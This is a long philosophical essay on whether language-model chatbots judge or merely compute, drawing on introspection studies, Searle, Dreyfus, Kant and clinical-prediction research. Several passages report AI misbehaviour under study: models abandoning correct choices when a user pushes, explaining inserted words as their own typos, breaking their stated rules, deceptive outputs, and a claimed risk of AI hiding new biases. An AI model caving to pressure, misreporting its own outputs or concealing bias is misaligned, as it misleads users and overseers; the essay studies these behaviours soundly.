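The experiments with stockings and faces are not very good tests of whether people know how they weigh considerations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which reports five studies with 1,144 people. Some participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options varied on nine attributes, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

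The researchers could estimate people's weights from their choices. Suppose one home scores 8 for size and 4 for its kitchen, and another scores 5 and 7. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.6 and the kitchen 0.3 values the first home at 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.0 and the second at 5.1, so they choose the first. Someone with the opposite weights values the homes at 4.8 and 5.7, so they choose the second. One choice rules out only some combinations of weights, but a hundred choices narrow them down considerably. The researchers also allowed for people who took shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute.

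The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of weights rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.) Many people had considered only one attribute when choosing a home, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

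Deciders might have worked out their weights by remembering their choices, or by assuming that they cared about what most people care about. To check this, the researchers showed each decider's choices to an observer and paid the observer to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the deciders' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Deciders seem to have known something about their choices that an outsider could not infer. They were worse at describing their method, and only 35% to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

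This is better evidence about judgement than the stocking experiment, because the participants were weighing considerations. But they saw all nine attributes on the screen and had instructions to pay attention to how they chose. They didn't have to notice any influence that wasn't listed. A person could accurately report that size mattered twice as much as traffic and still not know that they tended to pick the home on the right. The teacher may know how she balanced the illness against the delay, but not that she was in a good mood.

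Models have some knowledge of this kind too. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can edit a text so that its own verdict on the text changes. Larger models were better at this, and their edits increasingly targeted the evidence that people consider relevant. When a rationale in the prompt guided the models, their edits became smaller and more like people's, but changed the verdict less reliably. The study did not compare the models with outside observers, so it cannot show whether the models predicted themselves any better than an observer could.

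### Is human opacity safer?

Hill is willing to grant that AI systems are as transparent as people, but he rejects the premise that this makes it a mistake to ask for more transparency. In his view, people's hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe because they evolved slowly in similar environments, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. He says people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI system may invent new ways to be racist and hide them better. His extreme example is a machine that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do.

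These are reasons to trust machines less, but they don't show that machines don't judge. Hill himself imagines new kinds of humans who evolve as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to our concerns, and says that we should not entrust our decisions to them. Such people could still weigh one consideration against another, and we would worry about what they cared about.

Uniformity does help the evidential claim, though. Suppose the teacher knows that she compared the illness with the delay. If a colleague reaches the same verdict and gives the same reasons, she can reasonably infer that he made a similar comparison, because he has the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing. She can't extend this reasoning to a chatbot that learned to give such reasons in a very different way. How much she can infer about her colleague depends on how well she knows her own mind, and the study by Morris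 and colleagues suggests that people know their own minds better than the stocking experiment implied.

Hill gives no measurements of how uniform people are, and in one respect models are more uniform. What an investigator discovers about one copy of a model is true of every copy with the same weights, while no discovery about one teacher applies so exactly to another. But the next version of the model may be different, and teachers' brains will work next year much as they do now.

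### When to ask more of a machine

Other philosophers defend a higher standard for algorithms in particular situations, such as when a system may have a design fault. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. Its stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. An explanation from the intentional stance would be that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. That doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know that a single faulty sensor could cause a crash.

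Software is easier to inspect and redesign than a brain, so its makers have more responsibility for what it does. That is a good reason to demand technical explanations of machines, but it has no bearing on whether a machine judges. Zerilli and colleagues also accept a stricter standard where machines could become much more accurate and less biased than people. In 2018 they wrote that they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Interpretability research now supports the view that they can be, because researchers can change a step inside a model but cannot do the same to a judge.

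In the other situation, a system's internal features don't match anything that people have words for. A program may recognise dogs by an arithmetical combination of pixel colours that corresponds to no belief about legs or fur. Explaining its answer in terms of reasons would then misdescribe how it works. This could be a difference in judgement, since a process can hardly weigh considerations if nothing in it stands for one. But a feature that people can't translate may still stand for something. Researchers can name some of the features in language models, so the reply might apply to only some of a model's answers.

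### Reasons that people live up to

Another reply to the double standard argument is that giving a reason can change how a person makes later decisions. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when in fact his accent put her off. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she begins to check applicants' experience, so the reason she gave, though false of the first decision, becomes true of later ones.

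According to the view philosophers call mindshaping, people who describe their own minds are partly making a commitment, which they try to keep and others expect them to keep. On this view, we can often use someone's stated reasons to predict what they will do next, even when those reasons poorly explain what they have just done.

The experiments in which people invented reasons also support this view, and they show that mindshaping, which makes people more predictable, can also commit them to a mistake. Wu notes that people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen kept the new preference in later choices, and that reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that such a change in political attitudes could last a week, especially in people who had given reasons for the new view.

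A related argument concerns experts who can't explain their intuitions. An experienced teacher may know at once that an excuse is good enough, because she has worked through hundreds of cases and no longer needs to spell out the reasons. Her quick verdict is opaque, but it comes from weighing reasons in those earlier cases. Prejudices can become habits in the same way, so an expert's intuition is not automatically trustworthy.

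Mindshaping mostly gives us a reason to trust human deciders more. The recruiter did not weigh the applicant's experience on the first day. If judgement is weighing what bears on a case, her later consistency makes her next decisions better candidates for judgement but cannot change the first. Readiness to live up to a reason might be part of judging itself only on the stricter definition, which requires commitment to the verdict.

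### Does a stated reason bind a model?

The philosophers who make this reply had in mind a system in which one program decides and a second program explains the decision but cannot influence the first. In a chatbot, by contrast, the same network generates both the advice and the reasons for it. The reasons also become part of the text that the network processes when it answers the next question. Researchers can test whether they affect that answer.

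They do not have to assume that the reasons were there from the start. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a user tries to guess a number the model has supposedly chosen. If the model says the number was 7, this does not show that it had settled on 7 before the user asked. A reason given after the late-essay verdict may also be new, but it could still influence the next verdict, as the recruiter's did.

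*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer when that answer is visible and labelled as its own. When the researchers attributed the earlier answer to another model, the effect disappeared. The model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with that answer in view and 31.3% with it hidden, an insignificant difference, so it was not simply copying whatever answer it saw. This looks a little like commitment to an answer, though not to a reason for it.

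Wu tested whether 15 models would accept a false report of their own choice. After a model had picked the better of two answers and explained why, he thanked it for preferring the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. He then repeated the test but had the models answer with only a letter. Four of the 15 accepted the false report significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Seeing its explanation seems to have helped DeepSeek-R1 keep to its choice, though Wu thinks it may only have been matching text. Six models corrected him almost every time, whether or not they had given an explanation.

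People missed 91% of the swaps in Wu's other experiment, but comparing them with the models is unfair to them. They saw only the wrong answer, while the models still had access to both answers and their own choice. When Wu reported the models' choices correctly but pushed them to change, 13 models abandoned their choice in a median of 91.4% of cases. A person who gave up her stated view whenever someone objected would not count as living up to it.

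Models also often fail to report that their own output has been changed. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in the output of 19 models and let them continue. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies explicitly flagged something odd, but almost none said that someone had substituted a word. Some explained the word as the model's own typo or joke. Yet the swap lowered the probabilities that all 19 models gave to the text after it.

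The hardest test of a stated reason is whether it still affects the model's behaviour when it is not in the model's input. The recruiter carries her commitment from one applicant to the next, but a chatbot normally starts a new conversation without the old text. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked models for their rules in one conversation and tested their behaviour in another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, stated that it would not respond to requests that invoked discrimination, but it complied when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

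Pres and colleagues then trained models to be consistent, either by rewarding them for describing their existing behaviour more accurately or by rewarding them for following their stated rules. After the first method, a separate model that read these rules could predict refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. After the second, the share of harmful requests that models complied with on a standard test fell from 15% to 0.5%, without many more refusals of harmless ones.

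The second kind of training makes the model's actions match the reasons it gives, as mindshaping does for people. People learn to be consistent because others criticise them when they are not, and the training program similarly penalised the model for inconsistency. But the recruiter can keep correcting herself at work, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A new rule it states to one teacher on Monday will not affect what it tells another on Tuesday unless the product stores the first conversation and supplies it to the model in the second.

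None of these experiments tests whether a reason for one hard verdict carries over to another. A tester could let the chatbot advise accepting the late essay and then insert one of two reasons as the chatbot's own, either that the student could not have prevented the delay or that she had always handed in work on time before. The tester would then ask about a student with a poor record whose flat had flooded. Only the first reason favours accepting that essay. The tester would also need to attribute the same reasons to another adviser, to check that the chatbot was not just following the latest argument it had read. If its verdict depended on which reason was presented as its own, the teacher could use the reasons it gave her to predict its next answer, even if they had played no part in its first answer.

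## Can the same answer be both computed and judged?

Opacity aside, Berry's view of ChatGPT rests on the premise that computing excludes judging. His reason, taken from Weizenbaum, is that a logical process can have only one outcome.

Suppose a university department lets a language model decide requests for extensions. For one request, the model gives "grant" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, and the program samples one of the two. This process has two possible outcomes, so Weizenbaum's reason does not apply to it. But if 100 students sent in requests with the same facts, about 60 would get an extension and about 40 would not, and the difference would come from the random draw, not from anything about the students.

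Turing discussed computers with a "random element", such as an instruction to throw a die. He wrote that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He also noted that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because choices based on the digits of π would have a similar effect. If the department replaced its random numbers with digits of π, the program would have only one possible outcome for each request, and the students would notice no difference. It would be strange if this change determined whether the model judged their requests.

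Changing the temperature doesn't affect whether the model weighs the students' reasons. Lowering it makes "grant" more likely, and at zero the program always picks the higher-scoring token, so every student gets the extension. But the model computes the same scores at every temperature, so if it weighs the reasons, it does so before the draw. When a model writes out its working first, the draws also affect which considerations come up, much as a person may or may not think of a point, but this doesn't show whether the model weighs the ones that do come up.

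A person may also be able to reach only one verdict in a given case. If the state of the teacher's brain and the facts about the late essay determined that she would accept it, she could still have reached that verdict by thinking about the father's illness. We also hope that she would treat identical cases alike.

The phrase "only one outcome" can mean that the rules allow only one correct answer, or that the process can produce only one. Turing made a similar distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, since a faulty traffic light might show red and green together. But he denied that the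 absence of complete rules shows that people lack complete laws of behaviour.

The chess tournament judge has only one ruling available because a rule of conduct settles the matter. The model at zero temperature also gives only one answer, but because of how the program works. The handbook's phrase "good cause" still doesn't settle whether to accept the essay. Judgement, as defined at the start, requires a case that no fixed rule settles, and a deterministic process can be given such a case.

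### Describing one process at several levels

Many philosophers and psychologists think that human thinking is itself a kind of computation. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed this view, the computational theory of mind, in the 1960s and 1970s. In Fodor's version, the teacher has inner states that represent the illness and the deadline, and she reasons by transforming those states according to their form alone. The theory is attractive because it explains how a physical thing could reason. Logicians had shown that a machine responding only to the shapes of symbols can draw true conclusions from true statements.

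If the theory is right, the teacher's verdict is both computed and judged, so the premise that computing excludes judging is false. It would not follow that every computation is a judgement, and nobody thinks that Weizenbaum's stones and die judge anything. Many philosophers reject the theory, but anyone who relies on the premise has to show that the theory is false of judgement, and Berry does not try to in his essay.

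The neuroscientist David Marr provided a useful way to describe such systems. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply his three levels to models like ChatGPT. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how something physical carries out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the order of the shopping doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level it might add the digits from right to left and carry. At the implementation level it may consist of gears or transistors. (Marr's term is confusing here, because a description at his "computational" level is the least like calling something a mere computation.)

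In *Judging Computation*, Berry's phrase "cascading flow" of logical functions describes the machinery. One could describe the teacher's verdict in the same way, as the result of electrical and chemical signals cascading through nerve tissue. That description is true, but nobody concludes from it that she did not consider the father's illness. Neither description includes what problem the process solves or what it takes into account.

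Daniel Dennett, in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), distinguished what a person does from what the person's parts do. A person feels pain and pulls their hand off a stove, but no nerve cell in the arm feels pain or wants to move. In the same way, no cell in the teacher's brain accepts an essay. As with Newman's coloured stones in Ravenna, we can know what each part does without knowing what the parts make up together. So the chatbot might judge even if no single logical function in it does.

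Showing that "it weighs the student's reasons" correctly describes the model requires evidence about which problem the model solves. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which a model's basic training objective, predicting the next token, seems to have interfered with another task. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A program that counted the letters would not show this gap. Similarly, if the model's advice about the essay depended on how often such discussions end in "accept it", whatever the facts, the model would not be weighing the facts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later stages of training give models objectives besides prediction, so the experiment shows a problem to check for but doesn't measure how current models behave.

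Berry reports that Weizenbaum feared people would come to think of judgement as a series of calculations. According to the computational theory of mind, judgement is a series of calculations, but the theory has no implications for which decisions people should hand over to computers. Berry prefers to treat the limits of computation as an ethical question. Someone could therefore believe that the model judges extension requests and still think the department should not let it decide them.

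### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle gives the best-known argument that running a program is never enough for having a mind. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook, receiving questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He follows rules about the shapes of the characters and produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that no program could give a computer understanding either.

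In a version for language models, the room would contain filing cabinets full of the model's weights. The teacher would post her question in Chinese, and the person inside would multiply and add by hand. Producing a single token could take centuries. The person would not know that the question was about an essay, let alone that the student's father was ill.

Searle added that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them wet, so nobody should expect a simulation of thinking to think. The comparison doesn't hold for every activity, since a program that simulates a person adding 36 and 59 does produce their sum. Judging may be more like adding than raining, because it produces a verdict the teacher can use. Searle later argued that even a pocket calculator adds only in the sense that people interpret its symbols as numbers. If so, the chatbot's words are advice only because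 the teacher reads them as advice.

A common reply to Searle is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand what the person does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese. But he would then be running a process whose contents he could not access, so his ignorance would be poor evidence about that process. Someone who searched the filing cabinets might find a pattern of numbers that was active for hospitals, change it and see the advice change, as researchers have done with other concepts. Searle would say that the pattern is about hospitals only for the person searching. The disagreement then depends on whether weighing an illness requires a state that is about the illness however anyone interprets it.

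Even if Searle is right, computing does not exclude judging. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he accepted that they can also be correctly described as running programs. On his view, the teacher's verdict could be both computed and judged, but the causal powers of her brain would make it a judgement. He would say that the chatbot does not judge, because its program is not enough and its chips lack those powers. No one has established what those powers are.

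*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, describes in more detail how systems running the same program might differ. For Marr, Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand could implement the same algorithm. The paper divides Marr's implementation level into a system's causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. If any of these matters to judgement, two systems could run the same algorithm while only one of them judges.

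In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed an entirely mechanical computer that, with enough storage and time, could have computed whatever an electronic one can. Turing therefore called it a "superstition" to attach importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems both use electricity. His argument works well for what a machine can compute, but it doesn't show that judging depends only on what a system computes, a claim Searle denied.

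### Experts who don't follow rules

Hubert Dreyfus had a different objection. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work with his brother Stuart, he argued that experts do not reach their verdicts by following rules. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road. A new teacher might have a list on which illness is an excuse and computer trouble is not. On Dreyfus's view, an experienced teacher does not reach her verdict by applying that list very fast. Going back to explicit rules could make her decisions worse.

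This was a powerful criticism of the AI of his time, which relied on rules that programmers wrote. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into rules. These programs were useful for some narrow tasks but often failed when a case did not fit the rules.

A language model has no such list for late essays. As Ku and colleagues note, training produces its algorithms and representations, and nobody programs them in. The program does follow rules for multiplying and adding, but these are the same whether the question is about an essay or a recipe. Turing considered a similar puzzle about how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules determine everything it will do. He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind" than the permanent ones. In a language model, learning changes the weights.

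Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models' skills go beyond any rules that people could read. Cheng reasons that a set of readable rules describing everything a model can do would amount to an expert system, and that no such set exists because expert systems have always been weaker than language models. This doesn't follow, because those expert systems contained only the rules that people had managed to write. A set with billions of rules might do as well as a model. Cheng's conclusion is more plausible if "readable" means that a person could learn the rules and use them. In that sense, a language model is rather like Dreyfus's expert.

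We should also be careful about saying that experts don't follow rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that describing behavior with rules can be useful at Marr's computational level even if the underlying process does not use them. A child who says "two wugs" conforms to the rule for English plurals, whatever is happening in the child's brain. Dreyfus's claim is best understood as being about the process, which makes it an argument against handwritten rules but not against trained networks.

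According to *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Dreyfus also criticised both networks and rule-based programs for neglecting people's awareness of the world they live in. A model might lack this awareness, but Dreyfus's argument about rules does not show that judging requires it, so he would need separate reasons for that claim.

### A rule for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that rules can't replace judgement, because people need judgement to apply them. He defined judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. General instructions for telling this would be more rules, and people would need judgement to apply those too.

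In the late essay example, the handbook accepts work after the deadline for good cause, so the department adds that a close relative's stay in hospital counts. Then a student writes that the neighbour who brought her up has gone into a hospice. The department could define "close relative" and "hospital", but someone would still have to apply the definitions to the next unusual case. Dunn explains in *Reflections of Reason* that something must stop this regress for anyone to judge at all, and that for Kant it is the power of judgement, a skill people acquire only through experience. Kant remarked that a doctor or a judge can know the rules well enough to teach them and still stumble when applying them.

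A program with explicit rules for extensions has this problem. It can allow three extra days whenever someone ticks the box for a relative in hospital, but a person has to decide whether to tick it for the neighbour. The program seems to apply the rule, while the person does the part that Kant called judgement.

However, computers do apply some rules without needing further ones. Turing described the computer's control, the part that makes sure the machine carries out its instructions correctly and in order. "The control is so constructed that this necessarily happens", he wrote. The regress ends in the construction of the machine. A Kantian could answer that the machine only behaves in accordance with the instruction and does not recognise anything as falling under it. That may be right, but it goes beyond the regress argument, which shows only that whatever stops the regress can't be another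 rule, so it could be a mechanism in a brain or a computer.

Language models learn to apply phrases like "good cause" mainly from examples, and Kant thought that examples and practice sharpen judgement. He also warned that examples can accustom people to using rules "rather as formulas than as principles". A model could make the same mistake by learning that the word "hospital" usually leads to a yes. Kant believed that judgement requires a natural talent that schooling cannot replace, so he might have said that training gives a model the schooling without the talent. But he judged whether people had this talent by how they handled actual cases, and we can test models the same way.

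*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports experiments in which language models decided whether someone had broken a rule. Legal scholars had thought that machines would miss features of a case that are new but intuitively relevant. The researchers conclude that this may no longer be true, and that simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. The results are evidence that models can do some of what Kant thought no list of rules could. They don't show whether models do this by weighing, since a model could sort cases correctly by some other method.

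### When simple formulas beat experts

Long before language models, psychologists compared expert judgement with computations so simple that nobody would say they judge. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which both clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted outcomes such as how patients would respond to treatment. By his count, the formulas did at least as well in all but one study, and that one was really a tie because its statistics had exaggerated the clinicians' advantage. A review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

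In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) compared clinicians with formulas that imitated them. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights for the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then checked how well the psychologists and their formulas agreed with the diagnoses.

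| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights for the 11 scales | 0.46 |
| Three scales added, two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical formula imitating one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases. When Goldberg calculated the weights from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formula still did better in 72%. He explained that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they rate the same results differently on different days, while a formula rates them the same way every time.

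The mathematics shows what the formulas gained and lost. The correlations with the diagnosis are

*r*(formula) = *G* × *R*ₑ

*r*(psychologist) = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

where *G* is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with the best formula, *R*ₑ is how well the best formula predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ is how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist. *C* is how far the psychologist is right about things that both formulas miss. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The formula therefore gets 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. The psychologist loses about 0.07 of this by departing from the formula and gains back about 0.05 through insights that the formula misses, which gives 0.29, close to the actual average of 0.28.

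These psychologists saw variation in the answer mostly as a weakness. A formula that could give only one answer for each patient was more accurate than a person who might have given several. This is another reason to doubt that judgement requires more than one possible answer.

Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, arguing that formulas can beat clinical intuition even when their weights are not optimal. The formula in the second row of the table, for example, only adds and subtracts scores with equal weight. No one would say that it considers a patient's condition so, as with the ratings of news sites, accuracy alone does not show that someone or something judged.

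The formulas are also poor evidence about how the psychologists reached their ratings, because a formula can predict a person's verdicts well without working in the same way as the person. Many clinicians believed that they had to read the scores as a pattern, in which the meaning of one depended on the others. The success of the formulas does not show that they were really just adding up scores. Goldberg was wary of using such models as explanations, and he cites an earlier experiment that shows why. Yntema and Torgerson taught people to rate objects by size, shape and colour, using a rule in which the three features interacted. One participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers. A simple weighted sum that imitated his ratings reached 0.89, although the correct answers did not come from a weighted sum.

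Human judgement contributed to the formulas too. People chose which scales to measure, the imitating formulas took their weights from psychologists' ratings, and Goldberg tested everything against diagnoses that other clinicians had made. Meehl recognised that a formula can't allow for a fact that nobody built into it. His example was a man whose habits suggest that he will go to the cinema tonight but who has just broken his leg. A language model is better able than a formula to take account of such a fact, because the teacher can mention it in her question.

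The comparison becomes harder when there is no independent answer to check against. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. In some versions he deeply regretted the violence and joined a reconciliation commission, while in others he showed no remorse and ridiculed the court. The versions also differed in whether precedent required prosecutors to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. His later conduct was legally irrelevant, but the human judges tended to favour the sympathetic general and gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored his conduct. Law students in a similar experiment decided more like GPT-4o than like the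 judges.

Posner and Saran ask whether this makes the model a better or worse judge, and they think the answer depends on an old disagreement about what judges should do. Some legal scholars want judges to apply the law whatever they feel about the defendant, while others value a judge's ability to see when the law leads to a bad result. The students decided much as the model did, so the experiment does not separate human judgement from computation. Ignoring sympathetic facts could also be right in the war crimes case and wrong for the late essay, because the father's illness is the kind of fact a teacher should consider under the handbook's "good cause" standard.

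## What might human judgement have that a language model lacks?

If an answer can be both computed and judged, anyone who denies that a chatbot judges the late essay has to name something else that the chatbot lacks. Some philosophers think that nothing matters to it, or that it doesn't belong to a community whose members hold each other to their word. Others think that judging requires a single self-conscious thinker, or a human life. A language model may well lack all of these, but judging might not require them. Some of them also have little to do with how opaque the model is.

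### Caring whether the answer is right

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is manipulating representations without understanding what they are about, and he thought AI systems were already extremely good at it. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), quotes his definition of judgement as "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent. For Smith, someone who judges knows that things may not be as they appear, revises beliefs that conflict with how the world is, and cares whether their beliefs are true.

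Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes one of Smith's examples. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith argues that the computer could not represent this as a mistake, because it can't distinguish a particular stick from "whatever is in the slot".

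The chatbot is in a similar position if the teacher has mixed up two students, and it was someone else's father who was in hospital. Its advice applies to whoever fits the description. But a colleague who gave the same advice over the phone would be in the same position. If the teacher then explained the mix-up, the colleague would withdraw her advice. The chatbot most likely would too, and it could also explain how the two cases differ. That is more than Smith's computer could do. The remaining difference is that the colleague might be upset that she had nearly let the wrong student off.

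Smith thought caring was the decisive difference, and wrote of most computer systems that "Nothing matters to them". Mitchell believes this is still true, because chatbots can talk about their desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She offers this as her own view and cites no experiment, and it is hard to think of one that would support it. Keer was unsure how much of Smith's theory described a specific mechanism and how much was a placeholder for a theory that nobody has yet. Without an account of what caring is, investigators would not know what to look for in a model.

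Smith also called judgement the standard to which human thinking should aspire, which implies that people often fall short of it. A tired teacher may accept the last essay in the pile without caring much about it. If she still judges because she is capable of caring, Smith's distinction is about what kind of being she is, not how she reached this verdict. Otherwise, a good deal of ordinary marking is only reckoning. Smith did not rule out machines that judge. He expected people to live alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures" one day, but in 2019 he saw no approach to AI that had begun to address judgement.

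### Taking on commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom sees judging as a move in a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he considers a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured and not green. A person who says "That's red" commits herself to those consequences, and to giving a reason if someone challenges her. In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, her listeners keep track of what she has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it.

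If a colleague tells the teacher to accept the essay because a parent's stay in hospital is good cause, the colleague commits herself to saying the same about the next student with a parent in hospital, unless she can point to a relevant difference. She also can't later say that illness never excuses lateness without taking back what she said.

A chatbot is much better at this than the parrot. It can say what follows from its advice and what would count against it, and it can point out that the teacher has contradicted herself. Brandom can't easily object that it only produces the words a scorekeeper would produce, since he explains what people mean by what they do with words. The idea of responsibility gives him a better reason for doubt. When the colleague contradicts herself, she loses some of her standing, and people stop taking her word for things. When a chatbot contradicts itself,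 its developer may lose customers or retrain it, but it is not clear that the chatbot has any standing to lose.

Brandom's account also reopens the question of the two copies of a model with identical weights. On his view, whether a verdict is a judgement depends partly on how speakers treat each other. If people held only the first copy to what it had told them, it might take part in the practice while the other did not. The difference would not come from publishing the first copy's records, though, since people hold each other to their word without seeing inside each other's heads.

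### Thoughts that belong to one thinker

Kant held that the words "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's thoughts. In 1890 the psychologist William James illustrated the problem behind this idea. If twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence, however hard each man thinks of his word. Similarly, a secretary might know the deadline, a nurse the father's condition and a tutor the handbook, but nobody can weigh these facts until one person has them all in mind. For Kant, this person must also be able to recognise the thoughts as her own.

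He also distinguished judging from associating. Someone who has carried many stones may come to expect a feeling of pressure whenever they pick one up. If they judge that the stone is heavy, they make a claim about the stone that could be true whatever anyone had felt. Critics who suspect that a model merely connects "hospital" with "yes" suspect that it associates and does not judge.

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of technology at the University of Sussex, thinks language models do something like what Kant described. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), she argues that AI-generated text is "synthetic" because the model combines many representations into a whole, not because the text is fake. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), she defends this against critics and adds that the unity is "of a structure, not of a self". Kant's thinking subject, as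 she reads him, is a formal condition of knowledge, so it need not be human or even a person. She does not claim that models are conscious, and she leaves open whether they understand anything.

The way a model processes the question about the essay fits Fazi's account fairly well. Each layer brings information from "essay", "late" and "hospital" together in the same vector, so the facts are not separated like the words in James's example, where each of twelve men has only one word. A stricter Kantian would say that something must also be able to think of them as *its* thoughts. It is hard to say what that something would be. The same weights may be producing answers for thousands of teachers at once, and two answers to the same question can give opposite advice. A single conversation is more unified, but it ends when the teacher closes the window. Fazi avoids this problem by not looking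 for a self, so her account can't satisfy anyone who thinks judgement needs one.

Fazi holds that a model builds "a world within" from the relations among its representations and does not refer to our world, so on her view, when a chatbot invents a book, the error exists only for the people reading. Shane Denson objects in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025) that generative AI intervenes in "this, the only world". As Fazi reports his argument, we can call an invented book an error only if we assume that the model was saying something about the world we share with it. She answers that the model's world and ours collide, as ours would with that of visiting aliens, and that a third, shared world has to be built between them.

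If Fazi is right, the chatbot's advice is coherent but not about the teacher's student, so it is not a judgement of her case in Kant's sense. That gives us a reason to prefer Denson's view only if models keep track of things outside the text, which is partly an experimental question.

### A human life

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum objected that computers have not lived as people do. He thought that the problems a creature faces largely make it what it is, and that no machine could be made to face human problems. His example was a young man inviting someone to dinner. He wrote that a program might work out what the words mean, but he could not see how it would understand that the invitation expressed a shy person's longing for love.

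This was wrong as a prediction about what programs could say. A current chatbot that is told about the young man's shyness will explain what he is hoping for. Weizenbaum would have answered that the chatbot has never hoped for anything itself. The teacher has been frightened for someone she loves, and this may be why she sees at once that a student whose father is in hospital can't concentrate on an essay.

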